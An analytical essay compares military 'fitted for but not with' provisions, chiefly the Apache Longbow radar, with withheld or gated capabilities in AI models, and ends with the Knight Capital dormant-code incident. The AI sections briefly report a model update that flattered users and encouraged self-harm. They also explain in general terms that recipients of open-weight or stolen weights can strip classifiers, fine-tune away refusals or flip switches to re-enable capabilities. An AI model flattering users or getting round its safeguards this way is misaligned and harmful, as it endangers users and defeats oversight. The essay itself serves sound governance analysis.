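# Building for a capability without including it: the Apache Longbow radar and dormant capabilities in deployed AI models

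## What it means to build for a capability and leave it out

In the 1990s the US Army planned to rebuild 758 of its Apache attack helicopters so that each could carry the Longbow, a targeting radar that sits above the main rotor. It planned to buy the radar for only 227 of them, according to *Longbow Apache Fire Control Radar* (1997), a letter from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make choices that look similar when they release models in which some capability is missing, switched off or open only to approved users. Whether AI models should ship in that state, and whether anyone can keep the withheld capability off and check that it is off, depends a good deal on exactly what the developer has left out, which military engineers have precise terms to describe.

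### An empty mounting and a locked radar

Armed forces describe a ship, vehicle or aircraft as "fitted for but not with" a piece of equipment when it has the space, power, wiring and mountings for the equipment but not the equipment itself. The phrase comes up most often with warships. Leaving the equipment out lowers the purchase price, leaves room for later improvements to the design, and sometimes helps with secrecy. The practice assumes that if a war comes, there will be enough warning to buy the missing item, install it and train people to use it.

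This preparation is called a provision, and *MIL-T-18232B(AS)*, a US naval aviation specification for targets, defines four levels of it. Space provision reserves only room for the item. Weight provision means that the designers include the item's weight in the gross weight and the structural calculations. Power provision means that the primary electrical, hydraulic or pneumatic supply can support the item without modification. Full "provision for" an item combines all of these and adds the brackets, wiring, tubing and connectors, but not the nuts and bolts, so that a crew can install and operate the item without making any more parts. *MIL-S-62520*, a specification for military aircraft, distinguishes "space", "structural" and "complete" provision in much the same way. Suppliers also sell the preparatory hardware separately. Shephard Media's *A-kits to aid Link 16 integration for Venoms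 and Vipers*, a trade report on military avionics, lists wiring, trays, mounts and clamps among the contents of such a kit.

The Apache had generous provision for the radar, though not complete provision by the Navy's definition. *AH-64 Apache*, the U.S. Army project office's November 1997 plan for bringing the rebuilt helicopters into service, describes larger equipment bays and better electrical power and cooling. Aircraft built without the radar would be "configured to allow for future installation". But the radar also required more powerful engines, which many of those aircraft would not have.

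A provision does nothing by itself, because there is no radar to switch on and no code to steal. A dormant capability is present in the shipped product but unavailable in normal use. Suppose the Army had bought 758 radars, bolted one to every helicopter and locked 531 of them with a code. It would already have spent the money for the radars, and anyone who obtained the code could unlock one in the time it takes to type it, with or without the Army's consent. An inspector can confirm that a mounting is empty by looking at the top of the helicopter, but would have to understand the lock to confirm that a radar will stay locked.

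Ordinary software is full of dormant capabilities because copying a feature into every unit takes almost no effort. Programmers control them with feature flags, settings that turn a built-in feature on or off. Some military cases fall between the empty mounting and the locked radar. For example, a navy can install a complete weapon but put off buying the ammunition.

### Weights, fine-tuning, classifiers and tools

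Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets them. An algorithm feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and adjusts the weights to improve the result when the network makes mistakes. For a leading model, this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces what is essentially a very large file of numbers.

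Abilities such as translating French or finding a flaw in a program form during training, without anyone writing instructions for them into that file. Developers usually can't point to the numbers that hold a particular ability. The comparison with helicopters is weakest here, because a mechanic can unbolt a radar, while an ability in a neural network is normally spread through weights that also serve other abilities.

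Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to make it better at reading them. Developers also use fine-tuning to shape behaviour, for example by training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, it can add an ability, bring out a hidden one, or undo earlier fine-tuning, depending on who does the training and what data they use.

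The public rarely uses an AI model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Classifiers are a common component of these systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. A classifier can therefore block a request without changing the main model's weights.

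A tool interface is another component. A language model produces text, which cannot open a web page or run a program by itself. Developers add software, often called scaffolding, that reads certain outputs as commands, carries them out with a browser, calculator or file system, and returns the results to the model. Programmers can also reach many models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another, so customers can write their own scaffolding.

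### Five places to hold a capability back

A developer can prevent a capability from forming by filtering the training data, removing material on a subject such as virology so that the model never learns it. The result resembles an Apache with an empty radar mounting. The model's general command of language and science would support later training on the missing subject, much as the helicopter's spare power and cooling would support a radar fitted later. The helicopter's support was designed in, whereas the model's is a by-product of its general capability. Filtering also depends on being able to separate the subject from others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved how well filtering works where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, as offensive hacking and defensive security are.

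Another approach is to make the capability easy to separate from the rest of the network, which it normally isn't. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, build capability modules into a network from the start of training. Each module is a separable set of parameters trained to hold one capability. If the developer deletes a module from the files before shipping, the product closely matches the radarless Apache, because the remaining network can work with the module but no longer contains it. How completely this removes the capability depends on how well training kept it inside the module and out of the shared weights.

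The developer may instead leave the module in storage and switch it off when the model runs, which researchers call ablation. In the design of Roland and colleagues, this means multiplying the module's output by zero, which makes the module like a locked radar. A model with a zeroed module gives the same answers to every question as a model with the module deleted, and only the files differ. A customer or inspector who can only send questions therefore cannot tell which one is answering.

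In most gating, the capability lies in the model's ordinary weights rather than in a separate module, and the developer decides which requests or users to allow. The developer can train the model to refuse, place classifiers around it, or run a trusted-access programme that opens the capability to vetted users. Roland and colleagues point out that refusal training, output filtering and classifiers restrict what comes out but leave the underlying capability intact. This is the simplest equivalent of the locked radar, and it exists in current products. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for the approved users of Mythos 5.

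The last place is the tool interface. A model may be able to write a working command but have no way to run it, because the developer has supplied no tool for doing so or has confined the model to a sandbox, an environment that limits its access to the internet or to files. If the finished product contains the connection and a feature flag disables it, the connection is like a locked radar. If nobody has built the connection, the case is closer to the weapon without ammunition, because the model has the skill in its weights and lacks only a way to use it. Another machine can sometimes supply what is missing. Under the Army's plan, an Apache without the radar could accept a target from one that had it and still fire the Longbow missile.

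Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability that a model already has, does not fit neatly into this scheme. If it works, the model is like an Apache whose radar has been taken off its mounting. If it only makes the capability harder to reach, the model is like an Apache that still carries its radar, with another lock on it. The model's ordinary answers may look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes elicitation, which means trying to bring the capability out by clever prompting or more training.

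### Who holds the switch

The five places mean different things under different forms of release, because a restriction does little if the person it is meant to stop can remove it. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of release forms, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, code and training data are free to everyone. The main difference is who has the weights. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or the developer's partner, and users reach it over a network. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter.

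With a hosted model, the developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, change a classifier overnight or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give an example from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot reverse a release this way for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it released in 2025 and that users were downloading more than three million times a month. Websites that distribute model weights can take them down, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working and their owners don't have to accept updates.

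The developer of a hosted model may not be the only party that controls whether its capabilities are available. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline within days of their launch under a US export-control directive, as Quartz (2026) reported, and Anthropic later restored them. Customers may also have some control if the developer lets them fine-tune the model through its API or connect it to their own tools. The table shows who can enable a withheld capability in each case.

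| Where the capability is held back | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | The developer, by further training; customers too, if the developer offers fine-tuning on the subject | Anyone with the files, suitable data and enough computing power |
| In a deleted module | The developer, if it kept a copy of the module | Nobody by a switch; a recipient must train a replacement or obtain the missing part |
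| In a module that is only switched off | The developer, separately for each deployment | The recipient, by changing a setting |
| In the weights but gated | The developer, through its classifiers, refusal training and list of approved users | The recipient, who can leave out the classifiers and fine-tune away the refusals |
| In the model but without a tool | The developer, for tools inside its own product; the customer, for tools connected through an API | The recipient |

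In open-weight models, the two kinds of locked radar barely count as locked, because the recipient can remove the lock. Deletion and data filtering are the only entries in the open-weight column that take more than a software change or the removal of safeguards to reverse, and experiments must determine how much more. The hosted column holds only while the weights stay where they are. Bengio and colleagues note that anyone who stole a closed model's weights could strip its safeguards, as the recipient of an open-weight model can. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

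### What the evidence has to settle

Whether it makes sense to build for a capability and leave it out depends on three questions, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

Preparing for a capability costs money whether or not anyone goes on to use it. Every rebuilt Apache had the larger bays and extra electrical capacity, even if it carried no radar. A developer that trains separable modules, or runs classifiers over every request, also pays in advance and across the whole product. The expense is justified if enough owners later install or unlock the capability, or if keeping the option open was worth the money even though nobody used it. Purchase records and the later history of the machines are more direct evidence of this than any laboratory test.

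An empty mounting stays empty until somebody buys the equipment, but a dormant capability has to stay off despite users who want it, intruders who look for it, mistakes in the controlling software and any later change of mind by the maker. In AI, whether it stays off also depends on how much effort an opponent is assumed to make, because a safeguard that withstands an afternoon of prompting may fail against a week of fine-tuning.

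The maker knows, or believes it knows, what it built, but a customer, regulator or rival government has to rely on inspection to verify that a capability is off. For declared features, which the maker has disclosed to the auditor, the task is to test a known restriction. Undeclared features are harder to check because the auditor has to search for something that nobody has named and that the maker itself may not know is there. A helicopter has a limited number of places to hide a radar, but it is much less clear what a complete search of a neural network would involve.

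## The Apache Longbow record: 758 airframes and 227 radars

### From 227 aircraft to 758

In 1991 the Army's Longbow programme planned to modify 227 Apaches, about 28% of the fleet, and fit all of them with radars. GAO's *Longbow Apache Helicopter* (1991) gives the estimated cost as $5.4 billion: $3 billion to modify the aircraft, or $13.2 million each, and $2.4 billion for a new radar-guided version of the Hellfire anti-tank missile. GAO's *Army's Apache Helicopter Has Proven Difficult to Support* (1990) reports that the existing Apaches were fully ready for their missions only 49% of the time in 1989. GAO had wanted the Pentagon to defer the radar until the Army could keep the helicopters working, but a Pentagon board approved its full-scale development in December 1990.

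In May 1993 the Army extended the programme to all 758 Apaches. It raised planned missile purchases from almost 11,000 to over 13,000 but kept the number of radars at 227. Modernised Apaches were useful even without the radar, because the Army intended to fly them as armed scouts until a new helicopter, the Comanche, was ready, according to GAO's *Army Aviation* (1994). By 1994 the programme's estimated cost had reached $12.3 billion, according to GAO's *Longbow Apache Helicopter* (1995).

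The $6.9 billion increase covered more than preparing 531 helicopters for a radar they would not carry. Spread over those helicopters, it comes to $13 million each, almost exactly what the 1991 plan allowed for an Apache with its radar. The money also paid for new cockpits, navigation equipment and computers, which a crew would use on any mission. The estimate for the missiles rose too, to $3.1 billion before the Army adopted a plan to cut it. GAO also counted in escalated dollars, which include expected inflation, and the larger programme would run until 2014, when the Army expected to field the last of the 758 aircraft. It had expected the last of the 227 in 2000.

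None of these estimates lists the radar provision separately, and its cost would be hard to isolate because changes such as the larger equipment bays made room for both the radar and whatever else the Army might add later. Pentagon rules required a study of cost and effectiveness early in development, but GAO found that the Army had not completed an adequate one by the end of 1990 and still had not done so in 1995. GAO's complaint was that the Army had not properly compared the Longbow Apache with alternatives, chiefly the Comanche, and did not concern the number of Apaches to prepare for a radar. Still, such a study could naturally have covered whether 531 empty mountings were worth having.

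### What every Apache received

The U.S. Army's fielding plan separates the changes common to all the rebuilt helicopters, which the Army called AH-64Ds, from those that came with the radar. Along with the larger equipment bays, extra electrical power and better cooling, every airframe received:

- two weapons processors and two system processors
- a redesigned cockpit with digital displays
- satellite navigation combined with an inertial unit
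- a modem for exchanging target data
- launchers that could fire both the laser-guided and the radar-guided Hellfire

The radar needed the space, power and cooling, but other equipment benefited too. The new cooling system, for example, replaced one driven by a shaft-mounted compressor that GAO called "often troublesome". GAO's 1991 list of airframe changes also includes new wiring for the radar, though at that time the Army planned to modify only aircraft that would carry the radar.

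The mission kit added the radar and a radar frequency interferometer, a passive receiver that detects enemy radars, identifies them from a stored library and shows the crew where they are. Two stronger engines, T700-GE-701Cs, went with the kit, and their extra power matters most in thin, hot air. According to the Army's figures, each 701C produces 1,404 horsepower at 4,000 feet and 95 degrees Fahrenheit, about 8% more than the 1,301 horsepower of the older 701.

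The Army saved a large sum by leaving out the radars, though estimates of the amount depend on the price used. In January 1997 GAO reported that the Army had planned to pay $3.2 million for each radar in the second production batch but would pay $6.5 million, after cutting the batch from 24 radars to 11 as costs rose. Radars for the other 531 helicopters would have cost about $1.7 billion at the planced price and about $3.5 billion at the actual price. The second figure is probably too high, because ordering hundreds more radars would have lowered the price.

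The radar's design was also unsettled. The transmitters in the first ten radars failed initial cold-weather tests, one of the main suppliers was about to stop production, and the Army planned to switch to a redesigned transmitter after the first 21 radars. GAO's *Apache Longbow Helicopter* (1997) advised waiting until the new transmitter passed its tests before signing a multiyear production contract. The Army signed in January 1998, then shelved the new transmitter and went back to the original. An order for 758 radars would have exposed more than three times as many aircraft to the same uncertainty.

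The missiles had the opposite problem, because they would arrive too early. The Army planned to receive the last of 13,311 missiles in 2005, nine years before the last helicopters. GAO calculated that the order was about 3,200 missiles too large because the Army had used the wrong model, an error worth $540 million to $750 million. GAO expected that by 2010 more than 6,000 missiles would have spent at least half of their ten-year design life waiting for a helicopter. An empty bracket does not expire in this way, although the airframe around it does age.

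### Nine with radar and fifteen without

The Army planned to mix the two kinds of aircraft in each unit. A standard attack battalion of 24 Apaches would have nine with the radar and 15 without, and a smaller cavalry unit would have six with it and ten without. The Army's schedule for its US-based units also included 23 spare aircraft, which would have no radars.

The mix worked because one crew could find a target for another to shoot at. The crew of a radar-equipped Apache would hide behind a hill or a line of trees with only the dome above the rotor showing. The radar would scan the battlefield, sort targets by type and rank them by importance. The crew would then drop out of sight and send the details by modem to an Apache without a radar, whose crew would fire a Longbow missile.

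This was possible because the missile has its own small radar in the nose. It can lock onto a moving target, or a stationary one nearby, before launch, and it locks onto a distant stationary target shortly after launch. The crew does not have to guide it, whereas with the older Hellfire somebody had to keep a laser on the target, often in view of the enemy, until the missile struck. Crews without a radar could also use their own optical sight to give the missile a target, but they could not search a wide area quickly, or through smoke and fog, without help from another aircraft.

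Fifteen of the 24 helicopters had empty radar mountings, but the Army had equipped them to use data from other helicopters' radars from their first day in service. This also required engines strong enough for the helicopters to stay together and a radio that worked from behind a hill.

### Weaker engines and too few radios

The 531 helicopters without radars kept the older 701 engines. The Army required them to climb at least as well as the radar-equipped aircraft, but the contractor reported that they climbed significantly worse. According to GAO's *Army Aviation* (1998), the Army put the price of upgrading the engines at about $1.1 million per aircraft, or some $600 million for all 531.

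The November 1997 fielding plan had described such an upgrade as "presently unfunded". By September 1998 the Army had included it in its future funding plans, but there is little sign that it followed through quickly. *AH-64D Longbow Apache*, a Pentagon test report for fiscal year 2004, still describes the version without the radar as lacking the improved engines.

The mountings were therefore less ready than they looked. To fill one, the Army would have had to buy both a radar and an engine upgrade, for $4.3 million to $7.6 million at 1997 and 1998 prices, excluding the interferometer and labour. The Army might have been able to put off buying the radar until a war, but not the engine upgrade, because the engines also affected how the aircraft flew in the meantime.

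The radio problem affected the mixed battalion's central tactic. The existing radios could pass target data only between helicopters in direct line of sight, but the tactic required the crew with the radar to hide. The Army planned to solve this with the ARC-220, a radio that does not need a line of sight, but electrical interference and other faults had delayed it. The Apache Longbow would enter service in October 1998 without the ARC-220, and the Army did not plan to start testing it in the helicopter until fiscal year 2000.

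Even then, the Army had decided to buy the radio for only 379 of the 758 aircraft. A handover needs a radio at both ends. If the Army gave one to each of its 227 radar-equipped helicopters, it would have 152 left for the other 531, and more than 70% of those 531 could not receive a target while behind cover. GAO noted that broken terrain had already caused significant communication problems in the 1995 operational tests. In another phase of the tests, the crews had few such problems, mainly because the ground was flat and open.

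### The rate-of-climb sum

The dispute over the helicopter's weight was about whether even the 227 complete aircraft could do their job. The Army required an Apache in combat condition to climb vertically at 450 feet per minute at an altitude of 4,000 feet and a temperature of 95 degrees Fahrenheit. Climb rate matters because a helicopter with power to spare can escape danger faster.

The contractor reported a climb rate of 895 feet per minute, almost double the requirement, but at a weight of 16,535 pounds, after the helicopter had burned 1,084 pounds of fuel. The Army required full tanks. It also required eight Hellfire missiles at first, and a Pentagon council raised that to 12 in October 1994. The four extra missiles weigh 430 pounds, and the launcher and pylon to carry them weigh another 207. Together with the burned fuel, they would add 1,721 pounds.

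Army engineers told GAO that each added pound takes 0.839 feet per minute off the climb. The sums are short:

| Condition | Weight in pounds | Calculation | Climb in feet per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's figure, part fuel | 16,535 | none | 895 |
| Full fuel, no extra missiles | 17,619 | 895 − (0.839 × 1,084) | −14 |
| Full fuel, 12 Hellfires | 18,256 | 895 − (0.839 × 1,721) | −549 |
| Requirement | | | 450 |

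Taken literally, a negative result means that the helicopter cannot hold a hover and sinks. The factor of 0.839 probably does not stay constant over such large changes in weight, so −549 is a poor estimate of how fast it would sink. It is safer to calculate how much weight the helicopter could gain and still meet the requirement. That margin is 445 ÷ 0.839, or about 530 pounds, and the missing fuel alone weighs double that. In September 1995 the Army's analysis agency had concluded that neither version could meet the requirement without losing about 590 pounds, which is close to the 554 pounds by which the fuel needed to fill the tanks exceeds the margin.

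Leaving the radar off does not solve the problem. GAO put the radar's weight at about 450 pounds, so an Apache without it, carrying full fuel and 12 missiles, would still be 1,271 pounds heavier than the contractor's example. Even with the stronger engines, the same calculation gives a climb rate of −171 feet per minute. The contractor also expected planned improvements to add another 1,500 pounds over time. The Army had prepared the airframe's bays and wiring for future equipment, but the helicopter had no spare lift to carry it.

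The Defense Department accepted some of GAO's findings but rejected its recommendation to reassess the programme. It argued that earlier analyses had shown that the Apache Longbow met its requirements, and that the Army should judge climb rate and missile load as separate requirements. It also said that the official programme baseline assumed eight missiles. It said that existing equipment could carry large amounts of target data, and that the delay to the ARC-220 radio would be shorter than GAO expected. The department planned a review of the programme, but GAO objected that the review would cover trade-offs between cost, schedule and performance, not whether the helicopter could fight as intended.

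GAO had the stronger argument about climb. If the department was right about the missiles, the second row of the table applies instead of the third, but the climb rate in that row is also far below 450. The Army acknowledged in its November 1995 baseline that the helicopter could reach the required climb rate with 12 missiles only by carrying less fuel or fewer weapons. In the department's favour, a helicopter burns fuel on the way to a fight, so the contractor's figure may be accurate enough for many missions. GAO also took the aircraft weights from the contractor's reports without checking them independently. On target data, GAO answered that the existing equipment still needed a line of sight, which was the original complaint.

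A later comment from Boeing supports the concern about weight. T.J. Jamison, who handles Apache business development there, told The War Zone that with the AH-64D "we started to lose that sports-car-like performance" of the original (*Boeing's Plan For Modernized AH-64 Apaches Serving Into The 2060s*). Boeing gave the next model, the AH-64E, a new transmission and drivetrain so that it could use more of its engines' power.

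### The Army stops at 501

The Army never converted all 758 helicopters. It was already proposing to convert fewer while GAO was finishing its 1998 report, and it briefly considered fitting nearly all of them with the radar. DOT&E's *FY99 Annual Report*, from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes a plan for 530 conversions, 500 with the radar and 30 without. Every attack helicopter in a company would have had its own radar. If the Army had delivered its first battalions in the planned mix of nine helicopters with the radar and 15 without, the change would have meant adding radars to some aircraft it had already accepted without them.

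In September 2000, Cole reported in *Warplanes* that $2.3 billion would be spent on 269 more conversions, bringing the total to 501, and that the Army wanted money for another 99. Cole described the aircraft as radar-equipped, in line with the previous year's plan. But by 2004, according to *AH-64D Longbow Apache*, the Army had returned to 227 radars for the 501 helicopters, and the test office described the version without radar as "more affordable". Boeing delivered the 501st AH-64D in August 2006, according to the defence database Military Periscope.

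| Plan | Aircraft | Radars | Aircraft without a radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| 1993 | 758 | 227 | 531 |
| 1999 | 530 | 500 | 30 |
| 2004 | 501 | 227 | 274 |
| AH-64E, 2012 | 690 | 259 | 431 |

The share of aircraft with a radar rose from 30% in the 1993 plan to 45% in the 2004 plan because the Army rebuilt fewer helicopters while buying no additional radars.

### Removing radars in Iraq and Afghanistan

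Axe (2006), in *Older is Better*, reported that during the wars that followed, aviators in both countries had begun to take the radars off their Apaches. Army Lieutenant Colonel Mark Patterson had told the newspaper Defense News that the helicopter was "designed for a different fight than we're finding ourselves in now", and that the older AH-64A suited the current fight better.

StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2007) gives the practical reasons for leaving the radar off. Crews in Afghanistan flew at high altitude, where thin air provides less lift and extra weight matters more. In Iraq, heat and dust made the radar's electronics break down more often. The radar was also little help in towns, where crews wanted to see a target before firing at it. Without the dome and two boxes of electronics, the helicopters could stay out a little longer and manoeuvre better, and mechanics had less to repair.

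Sources disagree about how much weight the crews saved. Axe gives 1,500 pounds, StrategyPage 500 and GAO about 450. GAO's figure comes from the contractor's weighing of actual aircraft, and StrategyPage's is close to it, so Axe's is almost certainly wrong. Removing 450 pounds would add about 378 feet per minute to the rate of climb under the conditions of the official requirement, according to the Army engineers' factor.

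The removals are weak evidence about the rest of the AH-64D. In the year to August 2004 the Army had 128 AH-64Ds and 50 AH-64As in the two wars, and the AH-64Ds were ready for missions 84% of the time, compared with 80% for the AH-64As. The removals do show that crews could take the radar off as well as fit it. Because it was a separate item on a prepared mounting, the Army could leave it behind and still keep the cockpit, the modem and the missile. None of these accounts gives the number of radars that crews removed or later put back.

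### New equipment on the mast

The Army again chose a mixed fleet for the AH-64E, which it at first called the Apache Block III. The U.S. Army's *Longbow Apache (AH-64D) (LBA)*, an entry in its 2012 handbook of weapons, lists 634 rebuilt aircraft, 56 new ones and 259 radars. That is enough radars for 37.5% of the fleet, the same proportion as nine aircraft in 24. The Army later raised its fleet target to 812 and the number it was authorised to buy to 791, according to the Department of Defense's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR)* (2023). The 259 radars therefore belong to an earlier, smaller plan.

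The radar had improved by then. The AH-64E's version has smaller, lighter electronics that need less power. Its range has grown from five miles to ten, according to The War Zone, and it can identify classes of ships at sea. An owner who waited to fill an empty mounting could therefore get a better radar than one who bought at the start.

The space above the rotor also gained a use that was not in the 1993 plans. Military Periscope reports that Boeing chose the dome that houses the radar for equipment to control drones. A contract announced in January 2012 covered 18 sets of radar electronics and 14 data links that let an Apache crew steer an unmanned aircraft and watch its video. A high, clear position with power and wiring was useful for more than the equipment the Army had prepared it for, which is an argument for general provisions over narrow ones.

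Jamison told The War Zone that the dome on the mast was also a large source of drag, and that Boeing was considering moving the radar into the fuselage. The Army put the radar on the mast so that crews could look over a hill while hiding behind it. With small drones and shared data, crews can now find targets from much further away, and Jamison thought that in many circumstances they would need no radar of their own. Under the 1990s plan, an Apache without a radar depended on one that had it, but a future Apache might get its targets from a drone or a distant aircraft instead.

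Not all of the old mountings survived. In July 2012 Boeing received the first fuselages that Korea Aerospace Industries had built for the new model, with changes to the equipment bays. In 2020 the Army looked for contractors to take apart hundreds of AH-64Ds and recover components for AH-64Es. The brackets and bays in a discarded fuselage cannot be reused in another helicopter, whether or not they ever held a radar.

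### Buyers who added the radar later

The Netherlands is the clearest case of an owner that started without radars and bought them later. It ordered 30 AH-64Ds in 1995, put them into service without the radar between 1998 and 2002, and lost two in accidents. In 2018 it decided to have the other 28 rebuilt as AH-64Es. The 2019 contract included 17 radars, according to the aviation news service AIN (2022). About 60% of the fleet would have a radar, some 20 years after the first helicopters entered service.

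It is less clear that the original provision for a radar made this possible. The Dutch did more than fit 17 radars to their existing helicopters. AIN reports that the rebuilt helicopters use parts of the old airframes but that all their systems are new. Defensie (2025), the Dutch defence ministry's overview of its projects, attributes savings to the reuse of components and participation in the American programme, and does not single out the preparation for a radar. The ministry expected to have the complete modernised fleet by the end of 2026.

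The Dutch had used a similar method for other equipment. In 2008 their government announced that it would prepare 24 Apaches for a new self-protection system but buy only 17 sets. Such sets can be moved between aircraft, so a country that sends only part of its fleet abroad can fully equip those helicopters without buying a set for every airframe.

Proposed sales to other countries also usually included fewer radars than helicopters. Military Periscope lists proposed American sales of 24 Apaches with 12 radars to Qatar, eight with four to Indonesia and six with four to India. A proposal for Kuwait covered eight new helicopters, 16 rebuilt ones and 17 radars. These figures come from notices of possible sales, so final deliveries may differ. They suggest that equipping roughly half to three-quarters of a fleet appealed to governments with very different budgets and enemies. The Philippines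 is an exception, with six radars proposed for six helicopters.

### How many mountings the Army filled

The public record does not show how many of the Army's empty mountings ever received a radar. The audit and test reports give totals for helicopters and radars but do not track individual airframes. Lockheed Martin's *Unmatched Force-Multiplier* (2025) reports deliveries of more than 550 radars to 19 partners, but that total combines the US Army with foreign customers.

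Counting the Apaches with radars is also hard because crews move radars between aircraft. If a crew took a radar off one Apache in Iraq and mechanics later fitted it to another that had never carried one, the number of Apaches with radars would stay the same, but the number that had ever carried one would rise. Over a long enough period, most of the 501 airframes could have carried a radar, even though no more than 227 did on any given day.

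The Army's purchase plans allow a rough estimate of how many empty radar mountings it permanently filled. Its 2004 plan left 274 AH-64Ds without a radar. Its 2012 plan for the AH-64E included 259 radars, 32 more than the 227 it had intended to buy for the AH-64D. If the 259 include the original 227 in updated form, and every additional radar went onto a rebuilt helicopter that had previously flown without one, the Army filled 32 of the 274 mountings, or about 12%. The true figure could be lower, because some of the additional radars may have gone onto the 56 newly built aircraft, or higher, if the Army bought more radars as it enlarged the AH-64E fleet.

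## What became of dormant features in other machines and software

The Army seems to have filled only about an eighth of its empty Apache mountings. Navies have also built ships with provisions for expensive equipment but without the equipment itself, and some have added it years later. Other makers have shipped products with working features switched off, and some of those features later became active.

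### Spare space on warships

"Fitted for but not with" is "not a popular phrase with sailors", according to Aviation Week's *Australian Navy Upgrading Anzac-class Frigates*, because a sudden war can leave a navy with weak ships. The practice worked as intended on Australia's Anzac-class frigates, which received added equipment years after they entered service. But that upgrade was planned, so it doesn't show whether a navy could add equipment in time for a sudden war.

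A provision also limits what an owner can add later. Japan commissioned its first six Mogami-class frigates with provision for a 16-cell Mk 41, an American launcher that holds and fires missiles from vertical tubes below deck. Later ships had the launcher from the start, according to SLDinfo's *Designed In, Not Bolted On* (2026). To get 32 cells, the designers drew up a longer, wider follow-on class instead of reopening the original hull. Australia chose this larger design in August 2025 to replace its Anzac-class frigates.

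Britain's six Type 45 destroyers, which protect other ships from air attack, have a reserved space in front of their 48 missile cells. Crews often used it as a gym, according to the Royal Navy's *Destroyers' firepower enhanced with addition of Sea Ceptor*. People outside the navy had long expected it to hold Mk 41 launchers. These would have let the destroyers carry Tomahawk cruise missiles and ballistic missile interceptors, according to TWZ's *The Royal Navy Will Add 50 Percent More Surface-To-Air Missiles*. A Raytheon executive told the UK Defence Journal in 2017 that discussions about fitting the launchers were intensifying, but the idea stalled.

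In 2021 the Ministry of Defence assigned the space to 24 cells for Sea Ceptor, a short-range missile that weighs about 220 pounds, compared with about 680 for the Aster 15 that the destroyers already used for short-range defence. With Sea Ceptor in the new cells, the navy can reserve all 48 old ones for the longer-range Aster 30, and each ship can carry 72 missiles instead of 48. The government later said it was still looking at Mk 41 launchers for existing classes of ship, and the UK Defence Journal pointed out that the Type 45 was the only class that could fit them.

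The ministry planned to bring the destroyers into service between 2009 and 2013. The Royal Navy expected to receive the first upgraded ship by summer 2026 and the last by winter 2032. Under those schedules, every ship would go at least 13 years without missiles in the reserved space. TWZ expected a new class to replace the destroyers in the late 2030s, so the last one upgraded might carry its new missiles for only five to seven years. The upgrade costs £500 million, or about £83 million a ship. That sum appears to include more computing power for the missile control system, so it is a poor guide to how much the reserved space saved.

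The ministry had also relied on equipment for the Type 45 long before it expected to have it. The National Audit Office's *Providing Anti-Air Warfare Capability* (2009) describes a plan to add several items after the ships entered service. One was Co-operative Engagement Capability, an American system that gives a group of ships a clearer picture of the battle. The ministry aimed to install it in 2014. But in 2004 it had cut the planned number of destroyers from 12 to eight, partly because it expected this system to improve networking. It later cut the number to six.

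These cases do not show whether reserved space is good value. RAND's *Designing Adaptable Ships*, a study for the US Navy, presents flexible and modular designs as a way to cope with uncertain future missions, and possibly to lower the cost of modernisation or even of the original ship. To estimate the benefit, a navy has to value options it may never use. Mun and Housel (2016) wrote in *Flexible and Adaptable Ship Options* that the US Navy's shipbuilding office needed a new method for doing this.

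### Knight Capital's retired code

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital accidentally switched on a trading function that it had stopped using nine years earlier. The trades that the function made in about 45 minutes lost Knight more than $460 million. The function was a dormant capability because its working code was still on Knight's servers. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the incident in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

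Knight's order router, SMARS, took large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to stock exchanges and other trading venues. The router's Power Peg function included a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. They did not retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that it would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

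In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. They intended to delete Power Peg, so that setting the flag to "yes" would run the new code instead. Over several days Knight copied the new code to the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

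When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it had no working counter. The router turned 212 parent orders into more than four million trades, about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had unintentionally sold about $3.15 billion of others.

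Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Once the losses started, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse because orders with the flag set then started Power Peg on those servers too.

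Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the router. Staff watching the account had to recognise the problem and decide what to do while the orders continued. The Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that a simple second check of the servers or a test of Power Peg after the 2005 change could have prevented the accident. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the commission's *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (2013).

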